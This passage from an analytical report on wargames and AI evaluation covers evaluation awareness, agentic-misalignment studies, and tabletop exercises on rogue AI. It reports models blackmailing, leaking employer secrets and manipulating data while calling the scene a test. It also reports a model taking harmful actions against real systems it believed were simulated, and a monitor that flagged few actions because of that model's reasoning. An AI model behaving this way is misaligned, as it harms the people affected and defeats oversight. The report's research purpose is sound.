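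Asking the question also seems to have had a large effect. Even if all 69 undecided runs ended in blackmail, the total would be 149 out of 500, or 30 per cent, far below the 86 per cent or more in the versions without the question. Stopping a wargame to ask an AI whether it thinks the war is real may likewise change how it plays, even if it answers honestly.

### How well models recognise tests

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether it is being tested, by searching its reasoning for remarks about tests, or by looking for signs in its internal activity. These methods often disagree. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. *A Model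 Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's silence does not show that it missed the test.

Researchers tried to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then applied three kinds of tool for reading a model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

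The symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of the model's answers to a standard set of exam questions, but in only 0.2 per cent of runs of scenarios like the blackmail one. It also appeared in 14.8 per cent of conversations with real users. The model apparently mistook some tests for real use and some real use for tests, although a few of those users may have been testing it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar gap between models' internal activity and their answers. In all six open models studied, internal activity differed between test questions and users' requests, but at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no awareness of a test. Some of the internal difference may reflect the style of the questions. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model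 remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Some awareness of being tested develops without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during training to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model reasoned about alignment testing rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

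A wargame's task can itself reveal that the model is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably do not do yet, so a model given such a job can reasonably suspect a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in open models, awareness of being tested depends on how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario looks. If so, better maps and more convincing radio traffic will do little to convince a model that it really commands a fleet. A model that ranks targets or drafts supply plans has less reason to suspect a test, because armed forces now use AI for both.

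### Changing what the model notices

To find out whether awareness of being tested causes good behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and see what happens. One method is steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a concept. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes gave more misaligned responses when Anthropic weakened the concepts linked to testing. Another method is to edit the model's reasoning. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says that a model acted covertly more often after Apollo and OpenAI removed remarks about tests from its reasoning.

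Other results are weaker. Donnelly and colleagues cite work on open reasoning models in which adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers. Suppressing awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made it more willing to help people misuse it but had little effect on deception or power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report. Steering can also have side effects, so a model may behave worse for reasons unrelated to its awareness.

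In about 560 runs of three kinds of test, Google's Gemini acted unethically almost as often when it had clearly written that the scene was contrived as it did overall, which complicates the idea that awareness makes models behave better. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (2026) relates this to the purpose Gemini gave the scene. It behaved better than average when it wrote that it faced a trap or a safety test, and worse when it wrote that it faced a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In one run it wrote, "This is a classic AI ethics test", then manipulated the data anyway and praised the "incredibly clever puzzle".

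These are associations, and Google DeepMind does not claim that Gemini's interpretation of the situation caused its behaviour. They still undermine the common assumption that a model will misbehave at least as often in service as it does in a test. The rate in service could be higher or lower, depending on how the model interprets the situation.

### Two errors in a wargame

Suppose an AI controls a group of armed drones in a wargame, with orders to ask a human before attacking anything near a village. It may recognise that the game is a safety test and ask every time. This shows that it understands the rule and can follow it, but not that it would follow it in a war if asking meant losing the target. If it recognises the test and breaks the rule anyway, that is more worrying, because it had the most reason to behave well when it knew it was being tested.

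Alternatively, the AI may decide that the village exists only in the simulation and attack without asking. Analysts would then learn how the AI acts when it believes this, but not how often it would believe it in service. If it asks even though it thinks the village is imaginary, that is a good sign, unless it also thinks someone is grading its conduct.

Anthropic faced this difficulty when it recreated the cybersecurity incidents in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had correctly treated at least part of the scene as fake. The newer models' lower rates are encouraging, but the experiment could not show what any of the models would do to a system it believed was real. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably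 raised the rates.

It is even more dangerous for an AI in service to take a real war for an exercise. Anthropic suggests that because so many of its training tasks are simulations, its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. A military AI could acquire the same habit, since armed forces spend far more time on exercises than on fighting. Imagine that 99 of every 100 sessions it has handled were exercises, and that it now sees evidence 20 times as likely in a war as in an exercise. The probability that the war is real is

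(1 × 20) / (1 × 20 + 99 × 1) ≈ 17 per cent.

An AI that weighed this evidence perfectly would still conclude that it was probably in an exercise. It would nevertheless need to act safely, because a 17 per cent chance of killing real people is far too high to ignore. Mythos 5 did badly at this. In one replay it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it cut the estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent of all the replays in which it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked this question.

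### Playing a part

A model can also behave ruthlessly because its instructions give it a ruthless role, whatever it believes about the situation. It could play the role while knowing that its orders move real weapons, or decide that a war is imaginary without being given a role. A nuclear strike by a model told to play a ruthless dictator shows how far it will follow the role, not what it would recommend as a staff officer's assistant. The same caution applies to Payne's nuclear games.

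Critics raised a version of this objection to the blackmail study. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes one who found that the model's self-preserving behaviour seemed to depend on a single line in its instructions about the "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Google DeepMind later removed that line and other hints, and Gemini still sent the blackmail email in at least some runs. The line may have contributed to the behaviour, but it was not necessary for every model.

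Assigned goals had a large effect in another part of Anthropic's study, where the model could leak its employer's secrets to a rival. Claude Opus 4 leaked them in 84 per cent of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, and in 2 per cent when its goal was to put ethical principles first. With no conflicting goal and no threat of replacement, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked anything, once in 100 runs. The models therefore had no general tendency to blackmail or spy. But they did choose harmful means that nobody had suggested, which goes beyond playing an assigned role.

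Researchers also cannot assume that a model always follows the role it is given. In the Hoover Institution's crisis game, describing the players as pacifists or sociopaths made no detectable difference to three older models' choices. Researchers can find out how much a role affects a model's choices only by running the same scenario with and without it.

### Whether the cause matters

Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, but the company whose database it entered still suffered an intrusion. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls a belief unreasonable if it is false and does not respond properly to reasoning and evidence. Mythos 5's belief fits that description. A commander would have to treat an AI with such a belief as unsafe, even if it meant no harm.

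The cause of a failure matters for predicting whether it will happen again. If an AI breaks rules only when a problem looks like a puzzle, the danger depends on how often real operations look like puzzles. They may often do so, because enemies deliberately set traps and leave false clues. If the AI was playing a role, the result matters most when the deployed system will have similar instructions. For example, an armed force that tells its planning AI to win by any means should expect the behaviour it saw in the game.

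The remedy also depends on the cause. A clear statement about permission stopped Opus 4.7, while the research model needed instructions that allowed it to give up if the exercise broke down. In every replay with those instructions, it gave up within four turns of losing its original target.

An AI's false belief can also mislead whoever supervises it. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring programs, based on a Claude model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The program flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the program flagged about 50 per cent.

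## Officials facing a rogue AI: tabletop exercises on loss of control

Anthropic had detailed records of what its models did in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, yet changed its explanation within two months. A government under attack would have less evidence and much less time. In several tabletop exercises, officials and experts have practised responding to an AI that nobody controls. These exercises can expose gaps in a government's plans, but the AI's escape, aims and abilities come from the designers, dice or a person playing the AI.

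### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes it as a two-hour discussion in which participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and nobody plays an opponent.

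In the first turn, set in late 2025 or early 2026, someone has attacked software-controlled machines and infrastructure, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. The participants don't know who is responsible. They discuss options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a response to the president.

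The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven at the most senior level. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Much of the evidence therefore concerns what policy analysts think officials should do. All 11 participants in the last exercise were current or former officials, compared with one of the 12 in the third.

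### Incompatible responses

Participants' recommendations depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | What it would mean for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | An enemy to deter |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the AI spreads further | A necessary partner |

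Participants thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A wrong guess about the attacker would also be hard to undo. If American forces moved towards Taiwan and investigators then blamed an AI, the United States would need help from a country it had just threatened. Uncertainty about further attacks increased this danger by pushing participants towards more aggressive action before they knew who was responsible.

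The exercise did not show what would follow from a wrong guess about the attacker, because nobody played China and participants received the same news in the second turn whatever they had recommended. Similarly, the AI weapon in the Hoover game misfired whatever the teams advised. Smith and colleagues suggest giving participants in future runs a way to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing runs with and without it would show whether better attribution changes decisions as much as participants expected.

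Participants also looked for steps worth taking no matter who was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

### Missing plans and powers

In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might control, but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The government would need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants wanted physical switches, since a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over a network. Two groups discussed how putting such switches in so many products could threaten security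 and civil rights. Another group noted that the AI would probably have compromised the communications needed to organise a shutdown.

Participants were just as unsure about what they could do to the AI itself. Their ideas for attacking it ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They wanted rules of engagement for such an enemy. They disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, which might slow the AI but could wreck equipment the country needed.

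Everyone discussed a shutdown, which is unsurprising because the scenario raised the idea. It is more informative that nobody seemed to know how to carry one out. Most participants were not officials, though, and may not have known what plans existed, so this gap needs checking. Like the rule about federal help in Rubel's example, it concerns real plans and powers, so someone can check it without believing in the scenario. An official could ask who may order a company to disable its delivery robots, and how long the company would take.

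Governments have since filled some of the gaps. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published ten practices for preparing for and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents, as Townsend reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The practices are voluntary, so they give no one new power to order a shutdown.

### The same gaps without a rogue AI

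Exercises in Europe suggest that some of these weaknesses do not depend on an AI escaping. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals launch cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government has funded. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards becomes available for anyone to download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer can no longer solve the problem.

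The designers again decided what the AI could do, but people chose to misuse it. Officials still lacked a basic assessment of which infrastructure was exposed. They had no independent way to judge FlowGPT's risks, so they had to rely on its developer. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one.

The American and European exercises agree, which strengthens the case that governments are poorly prepared, though RAND researchers helped run both and used the same method. An exercise for members of the US Congress in July 2026 also featured AI-enabled cyberattacks, but the attacker was China (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

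### Who decides what the AI does

Robot Insurgency scripts both the loss of control and the AI's capabilities. Smith and colleagues write that they "chose to lean into" the risk of losing control of AI because people often describe it as potentially very large, though they acknowledge that it is unclear how loss of control would arise. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario the AI agents had already spread around the world before participants learned what they were facing.

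*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who think established security controls can largely contain the threat from AI agents. The exercise cannot test this view, because its designers assumed the controls had failed. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed make part of the scenario less hypothetical than it was in spring 2025. But the models involved were pursuing tasks people had given them, while the agents in the exercise have no known purpose.

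Intelligence Rising, a game about an international race to build advanced AI, leaves more decisions to its players. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play governments and technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, including safety research. A facilitator decides the outcome of the teams' combined choices.

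If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, the facilitator judges how safe it is likely to be, and a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe. Facilitators differed somewhat in how they judged this. When several teams deploy such systems, each team rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any system proves unsafe.

This rule makes a close race dangerous whatever the players do. Suppose each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, independently of the others. The chance of a good ending is then 80 per cent with one system, 64 per cent with two (0.8 × 0.8), and 51 per cent with three. The concern is reasonable, but the result comes from multiplying probabilities the designers chose.

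Some teams paused development at an earlier stage, but no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players worked in AI or AI governance, or were training to, so their choices suggest that knowing about a risk may not be enough to make someone stop when a rival is close behind. But the game also gave teams conditions for winning, and players faced no real consequences, so they may have taken risks they would avoid in reality.

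Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge limits in their evidence. The three facilitators helped to create the game and also analysed it, and they had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, to persuade players that it might be fast. Real progress was closer to the game's pace than to their own estimates, but this was luck, since they had chosen the pace for teaching and not as a forecast. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) nevertheless told readers that the project "validates growing alarm" about a reckless race. The game can illustrate that alarm, but its designers already shared it when they wrote the rules.

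In a tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, a person plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes taking this role in a game of about a dozen people. One played the US president, and another represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI grew more capable at the pace of the forecast. Dice determined the AI's initial values, and Adler's AI was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

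The organisers used dice because they think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. This is a fair way to represent their uncertainty, but they also chose the odds. Adler then had to work out how the AI would act, and he admits that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans. The game may also have let his plans succeed too easily, since a facilitator with a few minutes to rule on a plan cannot check whether it would work on real computers.

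A game in which a person plays the AI can still show how people judge an AI whose aims they don't know. Players have described a game in which the AI was secretly on humanity's side. Whenever its own government tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was holding back. The other players were horrified and assumed that it was misaligned. After the game, the person playing the AI explained that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. The misunderstanding was unscripted, and officials could make the same mistake with a real system.

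### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone assigned to destroy missile sites. In his account, a human operator had to approve each strike, but the drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. Trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communications tower the operator used to stop it.

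The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published the story, and news organisations around the world repeated it. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, which the Air Force had never tested. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

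Hamilton was right that people can learn something from the story without a simulation. If a system gains points only for destroyed targets, anyone who stops it from firing keeps it from gaining points. But a simulated drone could act as he described only if its designers had included the operator as something it could attack, let it fire without permission, and allowed the next strike to go ahead when no refusal arrived. An engineer could block this particular route by making every launch require a new human order.

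A real simulation would have shown whether the software found the loophole, how many attempts it needed, and whether a different scoring system prevented the attack. The thought experiment could not show any of this because its author had already decided what the drone would do. But Hamilton's position and the detail about the tower made it sound like a test result. More than a year after his correction, people online were still retelling it as a real test, with new details about staff halting and restarting the simulation.

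Reports of tabletop exercises can mislead people in the same way. Someone could truthfully report that senior officials in a RAND exercise faced an AI they could not control, without mentioning that the designers had written the loss of control into the scenario.

### Preparing without proof

Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can match people at every intellectual task, are too uncertain for governments to prevent every problem in advance. Policy will probably develop in response to crises, they argue, so officials should plan for some of them now. They do not claim that a robot insurgency is likely. Rich Girven of RAND similarly defends the exercises on the grounds that practice has to come before a crisis.

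This is a good reply to anyone who wants proof first, but planners still need a rough estimate of the probability of an attack. If a measure costs *c* and would prevent damage worth *s* in an attack, it is worth buying when the probability of the attack is greater than *c*/*s*. For example, a shutdown plan that costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage is worth buying if the probability of an attack over the life of the plan is above one in 1,000. The cost should include any new dangers the measure creates, such as hackers taking over the shutdown switches.

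The exercises cannot establish the probability that humans will lose control of AI, even though RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports having run hundreds of simulations of this general kind. A poll cannot establish it either. In a survey that DiMolfetta (2026) covered in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, dozens of current and former US officials put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Their answers show that the concern is no longer unusual in government, but they are opinions about an event with no precedent.

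Planners can partly avoid the problem by starting with measures that would help in other emergencies. Backup communications and a list of vulnerable infrastructure would also be useful against criminals or a hostile state, so planners can judge them by the probability of any major cyberattack. An electromagnetic weapon for use against a rogue AI is much harder to justify this way, because it would damage the country's own electronics and its value depends far more on whether the scenario is accurate.

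## What the cases share and how games distort

The exercises on loss of control revealed missing plans, but their designers had decided in advance that the AI would escape. The table lists these exercises alongside the earlier cases.

| Case | Who or what played the machine | Scripted or emergent failure | What came to light | What the game missed | What people did about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
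| Midway game, 1942 | No machine | Emergent | The plan had no answer to a carrier ambush | American carriers would be waiting | An umpire moved the carriers; the fleet did not follow Yamamoto's verbal order |
| US Naval War College between the wars | No machine | Emergent | A direct dash across the Pacific was unwise | The Long Lance torpedo and kamikaze attacks | Planners changed the strategy by the mid-1930s |
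| SIGMA games, 1962–67 | No machine | Emergent, by umpires' judgement | Bombing would not make North Vietnam give up | Players gave American opinion too little weight | Most officials who knew of the result dismissed it |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | A staff with a hand-built database | Emergent until control took over Red | The staff missed the preparations for an attack | How a long campaign against Red would go | Control refloated the fleet and directed Red |
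| Patriot exercises before 2003 | The real system | Emergent | Friendly aircraft often failed to identify themselves | How crews would treat false alarms in a sky full of friendly aircraft | Nobody fixed the identification system before the war |
| RAND's East Asia game | People guessing at a future AI | Emergent | Players misread machines' moves, and the first deaths changed the crisis | Whether machine speed caused the escalation | RAND called for more games |
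| Hoover crisis game | A script | Scripted | China's posture changed the teams' choices | Why such a weapon would misfire, and how often | Hoover ran more sessions |
| Army War College, 2025 | GPT-4o | Emergent | A team kept to an unworkable plan | Old data that sets off no alarm, as at Minab | The organisers published the finding |
| Payne's nuclear games, 2026 | Three language models | Emergent, with random accidents | Models made nuclear threats or strikes in almost every game | How a model would advise a human leader | Other researchers proposed controlled comparisons |
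| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Claude models | Emergent | Models treated real systems as simulated | An open internet connection, which Anthropic found only later | Anthropic investigated and changed its explanation |
| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | A script | Scripted | Participants did not know how to carry out a shutdown | How people would lose control of an AI | US agencies later published voluntary guidance |

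The two scripted games produced findings only about people, such as how officials chose to respond and which powers they lacked.

The last column is discouraging because only two sets of games clearly changed plans before the war that tested them. The interwar games led planners to change a strategy, while the Japanese games before Pearl Harbor changed the fleet's route. It is too early to judge most of the recent cases.

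### Three ways a game can fail to warn

A game may never represent the failure, umpires may overrule it when it appears, or players may find it and nobody act on it.

The interwar Naval War College could not have included in its games a torpedo that American intelligence had not discovered, but an organiser could easily have planted an outdated target record in the planning trials of 2025. Such omissions are hard to spot afterwards because nothing happened in the game for an observer to write down.

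Umpires overruled the carrier ambush at Midway, and control overruled Red in much the same way in Millennium Challenge. But umpires sometimes have good reason to intervene. Rubel describes a teaching game in which a small Red force battered a larger Blue fleet by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row, which happens about three times in 10,000. A student complained that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". One way to judge such a ruling is to ask whether the umpire would have made it if the sides had been reversed.

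The Patriot exercises and the SIGMA games each revealed a problem that people then left alone. Even the interwar success came late. Rubel writes that games in the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly showed that the US Navy would need bases in the Pacific islands, but supporters of a direct thrust prevailed until the mid-1930s. He calls such findings "whispers" because they are subtle or unwelcome and therefore easy to ignore. Officials have a partial excuse, because a large game produces many possible warnings but no probabilities to help someone who can act on only two of them.

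Several of these problems can occur at once. Patriot's exercises exposed one danger that nobody acted on, and they included too few friendly flights to represent another.

### Sponsors who want a concept approved

A sponsor pays for a wargame, approves its objectives and may have a programme that depends on the result. Downes-Martin (2014) writes in *The Three Witches of War Gaming* that sponsors often arrive wanting to promote an answer they already have. He lists three conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. All three may apply to an important wargame. These conditions do not prove fraud, since many honest people work under them, but they make a bad result hard to catch.

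Senior players can interfere too. Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while playing in it, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored it. In another game, a senior leader and the sponsor's representative insisted on changes halfway through, so analysts could not compare what they learned before the changes with what they learned afterwards.

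Repetition can make one person's opinion look like independent evidence. Rubel describes a military organisation that combined the results of many games and gave more weight to findings that came up often. It was mostly counting the comments of senior experts, and the same experts tended to attend game after game. If one of them made the same point at five games, the organisation would count it as five findings.

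Designers also favor the concept being tested when they assume future equipment will work. Halldale's *Gaming the Wargames* (2021) reports that a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan gave American forces weapons and software not yet in service. Even so, an Air Force general called the result a "pyrrhic" victory. The equivalent in a game about AI would be a planning tool that always performs as well as its maker hopes.

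A sponsor's influence usually makes its own system look safer than it is. Sponsors who want money to prevent a danger have the opposite incentive. An organisation that wants governments to prepare for a rogue AI would gain little from a game in which the AI stays under control.

### Games that reward action

A game's rules can push players to escalate even when nobody intends it. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three RAND games about crises between the United States and the Soviet Union in Europe. The two sides could exchange only formal notes and hot-line messages, all of which the control team screened, whereas real governments also talk through ambassadors and unofficial go-betweens. Players had little chance to explore what a note meant, so they tended to see a note sent without a military move as a sign of weakness. A team that waited often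 lost options it wanted to keep. The games therefore penalised both talking and waiting, which a cautious government would probably try first.

Control also kept one crisis going after Red indicated that it would accept Blue's terms for negotiation. Control played all the secondary countries. It had told Red that an important one was wavering in its loyalties, and it used that country to continue the exercise.

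Averch and Lavin thought that escalation might be much slower in a real crisis, but they were less sure that it would stop at a lower level. The United States had publicly promised to defend the places at stake, and those promises would put pressure on a real president too. They had no version of the games with more room for diplomacy, so they could not measure how much the rules had contributed to the escalation.

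Payne's scoring rewarded escalation more directly. A briefing can have a similar effect without any scoring, as Hoover's did by describing the ships' existing defences as inadequate.

### Stakes that are not real

Rubel writes that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in war. No lives are at risk, no subordinate commanders protest when a player puts them in danger, and nobody has to live with the situation after the last move. In Cold War games, Blue players often lost their amphibious ships because they had left them exposed.

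Thomas Schelling, an economist who took part in government crisis games in the early 1960s, reported the opposite about nuclear weapons. He told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he had expected it to be easy to bring a game to the brink of nuclear war. The first game he joined was meant to study events at the headquarters of the US nuclear bomber force, but in many games almost nothing happened there. The control team fed both sides false information to provoke them, but this rarely worked. Schelling concluded that senior officials would not do anything in a game that they thought would be reckless in real life.

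Declassified records support him. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button* (Pauly, 2018) found that senior officials in Cold War games held back from nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, worried about their reputations, or thought conventional weapons would work better. Players risk their reputations even in an imaginary war because colleagues are watching, but a language model playing a president has no such stake.

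Rubel and Schelling may both be right. Players can leave ships exposed through carelessness, but everyone in the room notices a nuclear strike. It is harder to tell how a game changes the way an officer approves an AI's recommendations. The officer may check them less carefully than in war because nobody will die, or more carefully because an observer is taking notes.

### Players unlike the real decision-makers

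*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that in RAND's early Cold War games, mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while social scientists showed restraint. The article attributes the difference to how emotionally realistic the games were, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of profession. Still, people working on the same problem at the same institution reached opposite results.

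Players who are too junior cause a more predictable problem. Weuve, Perla and colleagues warn in *Wargame Pathologies* (2004) that people drift towards the level of decision they know from their own work. A lieutenant who plays the president may spend the game moving ships and never ask whether the war is worth fighting. Decisions in a game also meet almost none of the resistance and diversion that even a president's rulings sometimes meet in government, as Averch and Lavin point out. A tabletop exercise may therefore make a shutdown order look quicker to carry out than it would be in practice.

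In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2011) goes further, citing research that suggests people cannot reliably estimate how they would have acted with different information. He infers that decisions in a game poorly predict real ones, whoever makes them. That inference may be too strong, because players make decisions rather than forecast them. Still, unlike leaders in a real crisis, they have the comfort of knowing it is a game.

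How much the mismatch matters depends on the game's purpose. Downes-Martin argues that Red must think like the real enemy if the game is about the enemy's intentions, but not if Blue only needs the most dangerous opponent that Red's forces allow. Similarly, a person playing the part of an AI must think as the AI would if the aim is to predict its behaviour, but not if the aim is to find loopholes in Blue's orders.

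### Failures that nobody imagined

In a 1987 essay quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2020), Schelling argued for games on the grounds that nobody can draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him". A person analysing a problem alone is limited to their own ideas, but an opponent in a game brings others, as Van Riper did in Millennium Challenge. A scripted failure lacks this advantage. Nobody played an opponent in Robot Insurgency, so the threat could do only what its designers had thought of.

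Designers also tend to script failures that players will notice. A ship firing on militia boats or robots attacking a city gives players something to discuss, but an AI that quietly deletes reports of ambushes gives them nothing to respond to, so designers have a practical reason to leave it out. The scripted failures are therefore sudden and obvious, although slow, hidden ones may be harder for a real headquarters to handle.

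Even a well-imagined scenario can go out of date. *Pathologies of obfuscation* (Kollars and Schechter, 2021) describes a Naval War College game about attacks on critical infrastructure that ran in 2017 and again in 2019. By the second game, the software, procedures and some of the organisations had changed, and financial companies had moved quickly to cloud computing. A game built around a particular AI model may go out of date even faster.

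### Adjudicators' beliefs that return as results

Umpires who judge a tank battle can draw on physics and on records of many earlier fights. Downes-Martin's complaint is about new problems, such as an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, for which no such records exist. In these games, the umpires must decide what could happen, then what did happen, and then what to tell the players. He calls the umpires the "dominant players", although most analysts study only the decisions of Blue and Red.

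A report on a wargame can present the umpires' opinion as a finding by the officials who played. Suppose the umpires believe that a rogue AI can get through any network defence. Each time the players isolate a network, the umpires rule that the AI has already spread beyond it. The players lose hope, and an analyst reports that experienced officials found the AI unstoppable. If the umpires had believed that ordinary security measures would work, the same officials might have left reassured.

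Kollars and Schechter report that wargamers have no agreed data on what cyber weapons do, because companies and government agencies each keep their own. Umpires may have to invent the effects of a cyberattack on the spot. They will have even less data for judging the effects of an AI that has escaped human control.

Fixed rules, like those of RAND's tactical game, make such beliefs easier to inspect but do not remove them.

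### CNA's classification of game failures

*Wargame Pathologies* came from the Naval War College and CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives. A pathology is anything that prevents it from meeting them, provided that a game could have met them at all. They divide a game into ten elements and list the ways each can fail. The table gives one failure for each element, with an example from a real or imaginary game about AI or command.

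| Element | Possible failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The design fixes the outcome beforehand | A developer's game in which its own AI cannot lose |
| Scenario | Players lack realistic options | Hoover's menu after the misfire, which had no order to switch the weapon off |
| Database | Information is wrong or incomplete | One accuracy figure that covers both missed threats and false alarms |
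| Models | Designers reuse a model outside its original purpose | A model of supply routes that decides whether an AI finds its targets |
| Rules | The rules do not suit the objective | Scoring that favours escalation in a study of restraint |
| Infrastructure | Stand-in equipment differs from the real thing | A chatbot that cannot send orders, in place of one that can |
| Participants | Players do not know the equipment | A staff that first sees its AI tool on the morning of the game |
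| Analysis | Analysts declare that the game validated a concept | Some coverage of Millennium Challenge |
| Culture and environment | Players will not go against their organisation's norms | A Patriot crew that has learned never to question the software |
| Audience | Players hold back because outsiders will read the report | Officials who avoid criticising a system they have just bought |

The classification is a useful checklist, because a designer who goes through all ten elements is less likely to forget one. It does not test whether a game's findings are true. A game meant to win support for a doctrine would count as healthy if it won that support, even if the doctrine was bad. Weuve and colleagues partly recognise this when they warn that a healthy game can have "noxious side effects".

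They also describe players who exploit a flaw in the game. A naval officer playing the computer game NAVTAG kept his radars off until the computer switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns. He knew from the switch that missiles were on their way, so he turned on his radars and fired. An AI that learns from thousands of simulated battles could pick up similar cues without anyone noticing, and its score would then overstate its skill.

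The list is based mostly on the experience of people who run wargames. Weuve and colleagues say their approach is not strictly scientific, and they do not estimate how common each failure is. Evidence for the benefits of wargaming is also limited. Halldale quotes Yuna Wong, who led RAND's East Asia study, and her colleague Garrett Heath as saying there is "little to no empirical research" showing that wargaming promotes learning or creative thinking.

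### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a game free of all these distortions would probably miss a rare failure. Suppose an AI command system fails in 1 crisis in 100, each game reproduces one crisis perfectly, and the games are independent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* games is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for ten games. To have a 95 per cent chance, the organisers would need 299 games, which would take almost three years at two a week.

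The same calculation shows that a record without failures proves little. The table gives the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of such a record.

| Games without a failure | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
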